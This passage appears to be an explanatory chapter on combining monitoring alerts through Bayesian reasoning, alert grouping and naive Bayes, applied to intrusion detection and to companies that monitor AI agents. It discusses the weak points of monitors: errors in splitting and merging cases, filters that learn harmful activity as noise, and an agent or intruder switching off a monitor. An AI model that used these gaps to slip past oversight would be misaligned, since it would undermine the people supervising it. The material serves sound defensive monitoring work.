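# Combining Many Monitoring Alerts into a Few Assessments

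## Alerts, base rates and the odds form of Bayes' rule

Combining monitoring alerts means turning the output of many automatic checks into a few judgements that a person can act on. Network-security engineers call this alert correlation. Doctors do something close to it when they interpret a set of test results, and companies that run AI agents now need it too. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on its own by running programs, editing files and calling other services. A company with thousands of agents cannot have people read everything the agents do, so software checks most of it and people review what the software flags.

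A *monitor* is any automatic check on activity that can raise an alert. It may be a hand-written rule, a classifier trained on examples, a second language model, or an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads an AI model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) instead of its text. An *alert* is a single report from one monitor that something may be wrong.

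Mirheidari, Arshad and Jalili (2018), in *Alert Correlation Algorithms*, list common problems with raw alerts from network intrusion detectors. There are too many alerts to check by hand, so staff check only a portion. Different sensors use different formats. Many systems attach no measure of an alert's reliability, or attach one that can't be compared with other systems' measures. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, quotes a survey of security executives in which 37 percent of respondents received more than 10,000 alerts a month. Of those alerts, 52 percent were false and 64 percent were redundant, so at least 16 percent were both.

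The person reading this stream of alerts needs assessments instead. An *assessment* is a hypothesis together with its probability, the evidence for and against it, and the action it calls for. A *hypothesis* is a statement about what is going on that would explain the alerts, such as "this agent is copying data it has no business with" or "this agent is running a security test that its owner asked for". Harmless explanations count as hypotheses too. Most of the work in making an assessment is getting the probability roughly right, which requires a few rates.

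### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, base rate and precision

For one monitor and one hypothesis, the *hit rate* is the probability that the monitor fires when the hypothesis is true, and the *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it fires when the hypothesis is false. The *base rate* is how common the harmful condition is before anyone has seen an alert. *Precision*, the share of alerts that are true, depends on all three.

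In an invented example, a company runs AI agents in 10,000 separate workspaces, each with its own files, tools and logs. The agent is doing something harmful in 10 of them, so the base rate is 0.1%. Monitor A, a text classifier, has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so it flags 8 of the 10 harmful workspaces and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens every flagged workspace finds harm in 8 of about 508, a precision of 1.6%.

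Monitor A is a decent monitor. It flags 80% of harmful workspaces and only 5% of harmless ones. Most of its alerts are false because harmless workspaces outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, and 5% of the harmless workspaces is far more than 80% of the harmful ones.

Researchers use the term "false-alarm rate" for different quantities. Erbacher found that some papers on intrusion detection defined it as above, some as the share of alarms that are false, and others as the share of attacks missed. He also found a published comparison that treated figures based on these different definitions as if they measured the same thing. For monitor A, the first definition gives 5%, the second 98% and the third 20%.

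### From prior odds to posterior odds

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before any alert, the odds that a workspace is harmful are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Among the workspaces that monitor A flags, the odds are 8 to 499.5, or about 1 to 62. Monitor A flags 80% of harmful workspaces and 5% of harmless ones, so its alert multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

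The same holds in general. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, for instance "monitor A fired". Bayes' rule gives the probability of H, and of its opposite, once E is known:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is the awkward term, and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

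or, in words, **posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**. The *prior odds* are the odds before the evidence and the *posterior odds* are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For an alert, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds: 16/999 becomes 16/1,015, which is the same 1.6%.

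Alan Turing (2015) reached the rule by the same sort of counting in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*. He wrote it during the Second World War, but it became public only decades later. He supposed that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in bed, and that a quarter of the men who die of other causes also die in bed. Learning that a man died in bed moves the odds of heart failure from 1:4 to 2:3.

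The absence of an alert is also evidence. If monitor A does not fire, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the odds fall from 1:999 to about 1:4,700.

The odds form separates the base rate, which sets the prior odds, from the strength of the alert, which is given by its likelihood ratio. If one workspace in ten were harmful, the same alert from monitor A would move the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a medical example with a weaker test than monitor A, a blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of 10.3. For an 80-year-old man with symptoms and an assumed prior probability of 80%, a positive result raises the probability of cancer to 98%. The separation is not perfect in practice. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which tests gave more false positives where the disease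 was more common, while their hit rates hardly changed.

The company in the example has two more monitors. Monitor B is an activation probe, and monitor C is a rule that reads network logs.

| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, text classifier | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| B, activation probe | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | 6 | about 300 | 2.0% |
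| C, network-log rule | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 5 | about 200 | 2.4% |

An alert from monitor C is stronger evidence of harm than an alert from either of the other two monitors, even though C misses half of the harmful workspaces. Because C misses so many, the absence of an alert from it is weak evidence that a workspace is harmless. The likelihood ratio for no alert is about 0.51 for C, compared with 0.21 for A.

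The probability of an alert "if the hypothesis is false" depends on which alternatives are considered. Turing warned that his own calculations treated the alternative as pure chance, when there were always other theories that nobody had yet suggested. A monitor's false-alarm rate is likewise an average over every harmless thing an agent might be doing. It changes with the mix, so a likelihood ratio of 16 applies only to a particular mix. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an example for agents that an attacker has taken over. With attacks in 2% of runs, one detector had a precision of 11.7% when all the other runs were ordinary, but 3.9% when they were all "hard" negatives, which the detector flags more often.

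### How low a false-alarm rate must be

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. He illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

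He then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, which would write about 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and ten affected records for each, so 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. With a more realistic hit rate of 0.7, precision would be 58%. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

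The hit rate affects precision much less than the false-alarm rate does. Losing 30% of the hits lowers precision by eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in false alarms makes the detector useless. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms, and that one should judge the false-alarm rate against the expected number of intrusions.

The odds form gives a rule of thumb. For at least half of all alerts to be true, the posterior odds must be at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must at least equal the prior odds against the hypothesis. For rare conditions, the false-alarm rate can therefore be no higher than roughly the hit rate multiplied by the base rate. In Axelsson's installation, with a hit rate of 0.7, that limit is 1.4 in 100,000. In the workspace example, monitor A would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0008, or 8 false alerts in the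 whole company. It produces more than sixty times as many.

Whether half is the right target is less certain. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, and found no experiments on how many false alarms such a person tolerates. He relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He acknowledged that his intrusion counts were also assumptions. The same calculation works with other numbers, and base rates in most monitoring are low enough that the conclusion would hold even if they changed greatly.

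Axelsson compared his requirement with the published results of the time. Detectors that flagged unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting it, although part of that evidence came from simulated traffic. Two decades later, Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still had a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100. He also calculated the staff needed to review alerts on a network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day. A false-positive rate of 0.37% would produce about 443,000 false alerts an hour, and at 12 alerts per analyst per hour, reviewing them would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The figure is so high partly because he counts single packets of data, and he grants that counting whole sessions would give a more favourable result. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate should state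 the unit counted, because it changes the base rate and the number of chances to be wrong.

Researchers know this argument but still overlook base rates. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alerts than its builders had expected, which they later traced to the base rate. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures. They advise researchers to report precision alongside the hit rate and to check that the test data do not contain far more attacks than real life does.

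Detectors for AI agents show the same pattern. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% on test data in which 87% of the agent runs had failed. At a failure rate of 5%, the same detector's expected precision is 25%, and at 1% it is 6%. The hijacking detector mentioned above has a calculated precision of 0.4%, or one true alert in 250, in a setting like the workspace example with attacks in 0.1% of runs. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4, which makes the detector weaker than the invented monitors A, B and C.

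### Why a higher threshold is not enough

Most monitors compute a score and fire when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision but also makes the monitor miss more harmful activity, because the scores of harmful and harmless activity overlap.

Suppose that monitor A's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful workspaces and one for harmless ones. A hit rate of 0.8 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 puts the two peaks about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the rest follows:

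| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 52% |

When the threshold is high enough that half of monitor A's alerts are true, the monitor catches only one in ten of the harmful workspaces. Real scores seldom follow a bell curve that far into the tail, so the exact figures mean little, but measured detectors show a similar tradeoff. For the agent-failure detector, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% lowered the hit rate from 63% to 58% and, at a 1% failure rate, raised precision only from 6% to 10%.

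Raising the threshold cannot always make false alarms rare enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that when scores take only a limited set of values, some harmless runs may receive the highest one. If 2% of harmless runs do, any threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 2%. Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. One of the detectors of hijacked agents had a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% on the test data.

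The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a popular summary measure, hides all this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it averages over every threshold, including those that no reviewer would find workable. The hijacking detector has a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, even though its precision is 0.4%.

Changing a monitor's threshold adds no information to its score. Monitor A gives a harmless workspace with alarming-looking text the same high score at any threshold. An activation probe or a network log may distinguish that workspace from harmful ones, because each uses data that the text classifier does not. In the example, an even chance of harm requires a likelihood ratio of 999, and the best single alert has a ratio of 25. Alerts from all three monitors on the same workspace can together reach 999 if their ratios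 multiply, which they do only to the extent that the monitors' errors do not overlap.

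## Grouping alerts that concern the same thing

Alerts from monitors A, B and C can reinforce one another only if they concern the same workspace. This is easy to check in the invented company, because each workspace has its own logs. Real alerts arrive with a time, the name of a monitor and some identifiers, and software or a person has to work out which alerts belong together. A *case* is a group of alerts that reviewers treat as concerning the same subject, such as one account, agent run or incident. Some statistical models infer the cases and the events behind them together, but many systems form the cases first and then score them.

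### Merging repeats

The simplest method merges exact duplicates. When an alert arrives, the software looks for an earlier one with the same monitor, subject and message. If it finds one less than, say, a minute old, it increases that entry's count by one. Otherwise it creates a new entry. Each entry should keep the count and the times of the first and last alerts, since forty alerts in a minute may mean something different from one.

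The window can run from the first alert or from the latest. With a one-minute window, a monitor that fires every 50 seconds produces a new entry every 100 seconds if the window runs from the first alert. If it runs from the latest alert, the monitor produces a single entry that never closes.

Merging also prevents the same evidence from being counted more than once. An alert from monitor A multiplies the odds by 16, so a system that counted three copies of that alert as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 4,096.

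Exact matching misses many repeats. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes alerts at a large internet company that come from one rule and differ only in the name of the software container. It also describes rules that different engineers had written to detect the same fault. Looser matching catches such repeats but can hide real problems. Yu and colleagues tested an older method that suppresses an alert if a sufficiently similar one arrived within the previous minute. It removed 87% to 88% of alerts, including some critical ones.

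### Matching on similar features

Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, replaced the exact match with a score. Their program compares each new alert with every existing case, one feature at a time. The features include the source address, the target machines, the type of attack and the time. Only features that appear in both the alert and the case count. Each feature has three numbers between 0 and 1:

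- *Feature similarity* is how well the two values match. For two source addresses, it is 1 if they are identical and still high if they seem to belong to the same part of a network.
- *Expected similarity* is how strongly the values should match if the alert does belong to the case. It serves as the feature's weight.
- *Minimum similarity* is a floor. If any feature falls below its floor, the program rejects the match, however well the other features agree.

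If every feature passes its floor, the overall similarity is a weighted average. With S for feature similarity, E for expected similarity and j running over the features,

overall similarity = Σ (E_j × S_j) / Σ E_j

The program adds the alert to the case with the highest score if that score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the alert starts a new case.

Suppose that someone probes a machine, and two hours later a flood of connection requests hits the same machine from an unrelated address. Target similarity is 1 and source similarity is 0. Valdes and Skinner set time similarity to 0.5 for gaps of more than an hour, and their table of attack types, which rests on their own judgement, gives 0.6 for a flood that follows a probe. Attackers usually forge the source address in a flood, so a mismatch there means little. The patent on the method, also called *Probabilistic alert correlation*, suggests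 an initial expected similarity of 0.1 for a source address in such attacks and 0.6 for most other features. The score is then

(0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.26 / 1.9 ≈ 0.66

If the source address had the usual weight of 0.6, the score would be 1.26 / 2.4, or about 0.53. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so the program links the flood to the probe only because the source address has a low weight.

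The same program can build cases in stages. It first sets strict floors on the monitor, the attack type, the source and the target to join repeated reports from one monitor. It then drops the floor on the monitor to join different monitors' reports of one incident. Finally, it also drops the floor on the attack type to join the successive steps of a longer attack.

In one trial, grouping alerts that concerned the same thing reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 cases. One case combined ten reports of a slow scan that ran for nearly six days from two similar addresses. In a simulated attack lasting about 15 minutes, more than 1,000 alerts hid the real intrusion. Combining each monitor's repeated alerts cut the list to about sixty. These figures don't measure how many of the cases were correct.

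### Linking one step to the next

Grouping alerts by similarity works poorly when related alerts look different. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that began with low voltage on a storage drive. The low voltage blocked disk operations, which made a storage node and then a cluster unhealthy, so fewer applications could connect to a data service. The six alerts the paper lists from this failure have little wording in common.

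In 2002, Peng Ning, Yun Cui and Douglas Reeves developed a method that links alerts about attacks on computer networks when one step of an attack may make another possible. In Cui's thesis, the *prerequisite* of an alert is what must be true for the attack to succeed, and its *consequence* is what may be true if it does. An analyst writes both for every type of alert. When alerts arrive, the software fills in the actual machines and times, then links an earlier alert to a later one if the earlier alert's consequence supplies part of the later one's prerequisite. A chain or network of linked alerts forms a case.

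The same method could work for alerts about an AI agent. If the agent reads a file of passwords, one consequence is that it can log in to a storage server. Logging in is a prerequisite for an unusual download from that server, so the software would link the alerts for the two events even if they came from different monitors and had no words in common.

Cui (2002), in *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation Based on Prerequisites and Consequences*, conjectured that linked alerts are more likely to be true than isolated ones. In his experiments, concentrating on linked alerts significantly reduced the rate of false alerts. But a true alert can stay isolated if monitors miss the steps around it, and a reviewer who looks only at linked alerts won't see it.

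The method is also among the most demanding, according to Mirheidari and colleagues, because the software must check each new alert against all the others in the current time window and needs an up-to-date description of the network. Attackers do not always follow the expected order. They may skip a step because they already have the information it would provide, or carry on after a step fails.

### Grouping by root cause

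Many alerts have a dull common origin, such as a badly configured server. Julisch, in *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, argued in 2001 that staff should handle alerts by finding and removing these root causes. Dacier and Julisch, in *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms*, describe a loop for finding them:

1. Copy the alert log.
2. For each entry in the copy, count how many alerts it covers, meaning alerts that are identical to it or more specific.
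3. If an entry covers more than a chosen minimum, stop and pass it to an analyst.
4. Otherwise, pick one attribute, replace its value in every entry with a more general one, and return to step 2.

Suppose that a log contains 300 alerts about outside connections by the package installer, each from a different agent run and at a different minute, so no two are identical. The software replaces each run with "any run" and each time with "night", and one entry now covers all 300. The analyst looks into that entry and finds that a scheduled update made the connections.

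Julisch proved that the general clustering problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly, and he used an approximation. *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis*, a later work on the same idea, reports that most root causes of false alarms were not attacks, and has analysts turn the clusters into filters. These filters need narrow conditions, because if the analyst in the example suppressed every night-time connection by the package installer, an agent that used the installer to send data out at night would raise no alert.

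### Choosing the key

All four methods depend on which fields the software compares. A *grouping key* is a field whose shared value puts alerts into the same case. Logs of AI systems can offer several keys, if the company records them:

| Key | Alerts that it brings together | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Everything in one conversation or sitting | Misses work that someone spreads over many sessions |
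| Account | All sessions of one user or customer | Several people may share an account, and one person may hold several |
| Agent run | One task from start to finish, including any helper agents | Misses a later run that continues the work |
| Model version | Alerts from everyone who uses one release | Mixes unrelated users, though it can show a fault in the model or in a monitor after an update |
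| Shared tool or resource | Alerts from all agents that use the same program, folder or server | A popular tool connects almost everything |

The choice can determine whether a pattern is visible. A second company, for example, might have 200 accounts, each running 10 sessions a week. The 2,000 sessions use 50 shared folders, 40 sessions to each. One monitor raises a minor alert whenever an agent reads a file of passwords, which happens in 3% of harmless sessions. One week, agents on four accounts read such files in three sessions per account and copy the passwords into the same folder. The monitor flags those 12 sessions and about 60 harmless ones.

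| Key | Groups in the company | Alerts in the suspicious group | Harmless groups expected to reach that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 2,000 | 1 | about 60 |
| Account | 200 | 3 | about 0.6 |
| Shared folder | 50 | 12 | practically none |

A reviewer who goes through the alerts by session sees 72 sessions with one alert each and cannot pick out the 12 that belong together. Grouping the alerts by account shows four customers with three alerts each, when chance would produce perhaps one such customer. Grouping them by folder shows one folder in which 12 of the 40 sessions have an alert, when chance would produce about one such session.

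The last column assumes that harmless alerts fall on sessions independently. In practice they cluster, because some accounts read password files as part of their normal work, so the four accounts are only a hint. Even the folder may have a harmless explanation, so someone would have to open it and check. It might contain a setup script that makes every agent read the password file, which is the kind of root cause that Julisch wanted staff to find.

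Splitting alerts by a key can also separate related alerts before they are compared. Kuang and colleagues first divide alerts by physical region and never compare two alerts from different regions. Their regions are isolated from one another, so this step saves work and avoids false links. In a company whose agents share a folder across regions, the same step would separate the related alerts in the case above.

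Software can group the same alerts under several keys. This gives reviewers more cases to read and more coincidences to explain, and one alert may appear in several cases.

### Splitting and merging errors

Grouping can go wrong in two ways. A *splitting error* spreads the alerts about one thing over several cases. Suppose monitors A, B and C all fire on one harmful workspace, but each alert comes from a different session and the software groups by session. The company then has three cases with probabilities of 1.6%, 2.0% and 2.4%, and a busy reviewer opens none of them.

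A *merging error* puts alerts about different things into one case, so each alert counts as evidence for the others. Suppose the company groups workspaces by customer, and each customer has ten. Monitor A has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 for one workspace, but the probability that it fires on at least one of ten harmless workspaces is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. If one of the ten is harmful, that probability is about 0.87. The likelihood ratio of "monitor A fired" is therefore about 2.2 for the whole customer, compared with 16 for a single workspace.

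If the ten harmful workspaces belong to ten different customers, the prior odds that a customer has one are 1 to 99. An alert from monitor A raises the probability to about 2%. Keeping the old ratio of 16 would give 14% instead.

One wrong merge tends to lead to others. A common method puts two alerts in the same case if less than a set time separates them. Karner, Landauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlertBERT* that a false alert between two unrelated attacks can then be close enough in time to both to join them. Valdes and Skinner's method has a similar weakness. It generally compares two lists by the share of the shorter one that appears in the longer one, so a case with a long list of target machines matches perfectly, on that feature, any new alert about one of them.

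Wrongly splitting related alerts into separate cases is probably harder to notice than wrongly merging unrelated ones, because nothing shows the separate cases together. A reviewer who opens a wrongly merged case can split it, provided that the software kept the original alerts. Valdes and Skinner's program keeps the identifiers of all the alerts in a case so that reviewers can inspect them.

### Fewer alerts and correct cases

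Recent systems have achieved impressive results, but researchers measure success differently. Yu and colleagues evaluated AlertGuardian using about 10.7 million alerts collected from four cloud services over nine days. They trained it on the first six days and tested it on the last three. It removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts.

That reduction comes from filtering, not from grouping. The system adds an imaginary alert that fires every minute, learns which real alerts usually occur alongside it, and discards those as background noise. It could also treat harmful activity as noise if the activity continued throughout the six training days. A filter could reach a 100% reduction by deleting every alert, so Yu and colleagues also checked whether critical alerts survived. They report that AlertGuardian kept more of them than the two older methods they tested, one based on clusters and the other on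 time windows.

A language model then summarises the remaining alerts. On the one service where Yu and colleagues checked the summaries, the model identified the right root cause in 90.5% of cases, compared with 64.5% and 67% for the two older methods. This comes closer than the reduction in alerts to testing whether the cases are correct, because the results were compared with engineers' records of the incidents.

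Kuang and colleagues measured how well their system, COLA, groups alerts, using about 500,000 alerts from the first half of 2023 and keeping June for testing. COLA first calculates how often two kinds of alert occur in the same ten-minute window and how closely their services are connected. It accepts pairs with strong statistical evidence and passes uncertain ones to a language model, along with the engineers' written instructions for handling each alert.

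COLA is scored on pairs of alerts. Precision is the share of the pairs it joins that are related, and recall is the share of related pairs that it joins. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was between 0.90 and 0.93 on three datasets, compared with 0.63 to 0.66 for the best earlier methods. Without training the language model on the company's own past alerts, COLA scored between 0.65 and 0.67, so most of the gain came from those alerts. A company that has only just begun to monitor AI agents would not have such a history to train on.

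Counting pairs gives large cases most of the weight. A case with 100 alerts contributes 9,900 pairs by Kuang and colleagues' count, and a case with three contributes six. Suppose a log contains one case of 100 alerts and ten cases of three. A system that groups the large case correctly and leaves the other 30 alerts ungrouped finds 99.4% of the related pairs, even though it misses ten of the eleven cases.

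Karner and colleagues also count pairs, but they score each type of attack separately and average the results. This matters in their data, where one kind of scan set off up to 428,000 alerts and password cracking only one or two. They started with 2.4 million alerts recorded in eight simulated networks, then rearranged them so that attacks overlapped or false alerts became up to twelve times as dense. Their system, AlertBERT, uses a small language model to learn which types of alert and which devices tend to appear together. It joins two alerts only if they are close in time and in this learned pattern. They compared it with a method that uses only the time gap.

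When attacks overlapped, AlertBERT clearly did better than the time-gap method, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.93 against 0.82. Results were mixed when extra false alerts were added. At three and seven times the original density of false alerts, the time-gap method had the higher average in three of four comparisons. At twelve times, AlertBERT was slightly ahead, at 0.98 against 0.97.

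Part of AlertBERT's advantage over the time-gap method arises because many of the attack alerts had times in whole seconds, which left the time-gap method with no useful settings below one second. The curves also show the best results over a range of settings. Karner and colleagues could identify these because they knew the true groups, but an operator has to choose one setting without knowing them.

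## Adding up evidence when alerts are independent

When monitors A, B and C all fire on one workspace in the invented company, a reviewer has three likelihood ratios (16, 20 and 25) and needs to combine them into one. The simplest method is to multiply them, which is exact if the alerts are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the reviewer knows whether the workspace is harmful, an alert from one monitor gives no further information about whether another will fire.

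### Why the ratios multiply

Monitor A fires on 80% of harmful workspaces. If the alerts are conditionally independent, B fires on 60% of those, just as it does on harmful workspaces in general, and C fires on half of what remains. All three therefore fire on 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of harmful workspaces. The same reasoning for harmless workspaces gives 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.003%. The combined likelihood ratio is

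0.24 / 0.00003 = 8,000 = 16 × 20 × 25

The prior odds of 1 to 999 become 8,000 to 999, or about 8 to 1. Together, the alerts raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 88.9%, although no alert on its own raises it above 2.4%.

Conditional independence assumes only that the alerts are unrelated among the harmful workspaces and, separately, among the harmless ones. They can still be related across the whole company. B fires on 3.1% of all workspaces but on 3.9% of those that A flags, because a larger share of the workspaces A flags are harmful.

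### A sum of scores

Multiplying many ratios is awkward, so most systems add their logarithms instead:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(observation | H) / P(observation | not H)]

The sum runs over the monitors, and an observation is either "fired" or "did not fire". With logarithms to base 10, the prior odds of 1 to 999 give a starting score of −3.00, and each monitor has two possible contributions:

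| Monitor | Fires | Runs but does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.20 | −0.68 |
| B | +1.30 | −0.38 |
| C | +1.40 | −0.29 |

Three alerts bring the score to −3.00 + 1.20 + 1.30 + 1.40 = 0.90, and 10 to the power 0.90 is about 8, the same odds as before.

In machine learning this method is called *naive Bayes*. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the prior probability of each class by the probability of each observed feature in that class, as if the features were conditionally independent given the class. Here the classes are "harmful" and "harmless" and the features are the monitors' outputs. The method is called naive because it assumes this independence, which is seldom quite true.

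Sensor engineers call this sum the Chair–Varshney rule, which dates from 1986. Several sensors each send a yes or a no to a central computer, which adds up the weights and decides "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The computer makes the fewest errors if it decides "yes" when the posterior odds are better than even, which in the example happens only when all three monitors fire. A majority vote would give every sensor the same weight, however often it was wrong. If the sensors are conditionally independent and their rates are correct, no other way of combining their answers catches more harmful cases for the same number of false alarms.

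When a monitor computes a score, reporting only a yes or a no still discards information. Under the bell curves assumed earlier for monitor A, a score just at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, while a score three standard deviations above the harmless average has a ratio of about 79. The figure of 16 is an average over all scores above the threshold. A system that receives the scores can use the ratio for each one, and the rest of the sum stays the same.

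The sum also gives each observation a fixed weight, whatever else has happened. *Preemptive Intrusion Detection* (Cao, Badger and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack in which this would be a mistake. Restarting a server's login service is usually routine maintenance, but after a suspicious login and the download of a program's source code, it may mean that the intruder has replaced the service with a version that collects passwords.

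### Silence as evidence

If A and B fire on a workspace and C does not, C contributes a ratio of 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51. The combined ratio is 16 × 20 × 0.51, about 163, and the probability of harm is 14.0%. Leaving C out of the calculation would give a ratio of 320 and a probability of 24.3%.

Counting silence can reverse the ranking of two cases. Alerts from B and C have a combined ratio of 500, so on alerts alone a workspace that B and C flag looks worse than one that A and B flag. But A's silence is stronger evidence against harm than C's. With silence included, the probability of harm is 9.5% for the workspace that B and C flag and 14.0% for the one that A and B flag.

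The full list of patterns, with the number of workspaces expected in each, looks like this:

| Monitors that fire | Harmful workspaces | Harmless workspaces | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.4 | 0.3 | 88.9% |
| A and C | 1.6 | 9.7 | 14.2% |
| A and B | 2.4 | 14.7 | 14.0% |
| B and C | 0.6 | 5.7 | 9.5% |
| A only | 1.6 | 475 | 0.34% |
| C only | 0.4 | 184 | 0.22% |
| B only | 0.6 | 279 | 0.21% |
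| None | 0.4 | 9,022 | 0.004% |

An alert from monitor A implies a 1.6% probability of harm before anyone checks the other monitors, but 0.34% if B and C have run without raising an alert. A reviewer who opens every workspace with at least two alerts opens about 37 and finds 7 of the 10 harmful ones. Reviewing every workspace that A flags means opening 508 to find 8.

Many systems cannot do this calculation because they store only alerts. The missing entry for C could mean that C ran and did not fire, that it had crashed, that its results were late, or that the workspace kept no network logs for it to read. The ratio is 0.51 only in the first case. If C was off for a reason unrelated to the agent's behaviour, its ratio is 1 and the probability is 24.3%. The company therefore needs a record of which monitors ran on which workspaces, when they ran and what data they had. The period matters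 too, because a hit rate of 0.5 over a full week is little help in interpreting the lack of an alert from C in the first hour.

The fact that a monitor is off may itself be evidence of harm if the agent or an intruder can switch it off. If C were off in 1% of harmless workspaces and 5% of harmful ones, "C was off" would have a likelihood ratio of 5. Together with alerts from A and B, it would give a 62% probability of harm. Cao and colleagues describe an attack in October 2010 that left only two recorded events, an unusual login and the disabling of the log of typed commands. A system that treated the lack of later events as evidence of safety would have been wrong.

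### More than two hypotheses

"Harmless" covers very different activities, some of which look a lot like harm. One is authorised red-teaming, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. Another is an unusual but legitimate task, such as moving a department's files to a new server.

To extend the rule to several hypotheses and observations, an analyst multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of each observation under that hypothesis, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. In a variation on the example, the company has 105 more workspaces, five for red-teaming and 100 for moving files. All three monitors fire on one workspace.

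| Hypothesis | Workspaces | A fires | B fires | C fires | Expected with all three alerts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 67% |
| Authorised red-teaming | 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Moving files | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Ordinary work | 9,990 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 8% |

The 105 extra workspaces are about 1% of the total, yet they lower the probability of harm from 88.9% to 67%.

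The calculation also shows that the reviewer should next check a register of approved tests, which helps distinguish harmful use from red-teaming. Another text classifier like A would leave the odds between the two at 4 to 1, because it fires equally often on both. If the register lists 90% of red-teaming workspaces and mistakenly lists 0.1% of all others, finding this workspace in it would make red-teaming more than 99% likely. Not finding it would raise the probability of harm to 78%.

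Merging the harmless hypotheses back into one would break the independence assumption. Based on the three average false-alarm rates, we would expect about 0.4 of the 10,095 harmless workspaces to have three false alerts if the alerts were independent. The table gives 1.2 because red-teaming and file transfers set off several monitors at once. Treating red-teaming and file transfers as separate hypotheses removes this error, but only for explanations that somebody thought of in advance.

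### Finding stolen accounts

*Identifying Compromised Users in Shared Computing Infrastructures* (Pecchia, Sharma and colleagues, 2011) tested the method on three years of stolen-password incidents at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. An intruder with a stolen password looks at first like the legitimate user. The study combined alerts from intrusion detectors, records of network traffic and information from users' profiles in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Naive Bayes is a very simple Bayesian network in which every observation depends only on the hypothesis.

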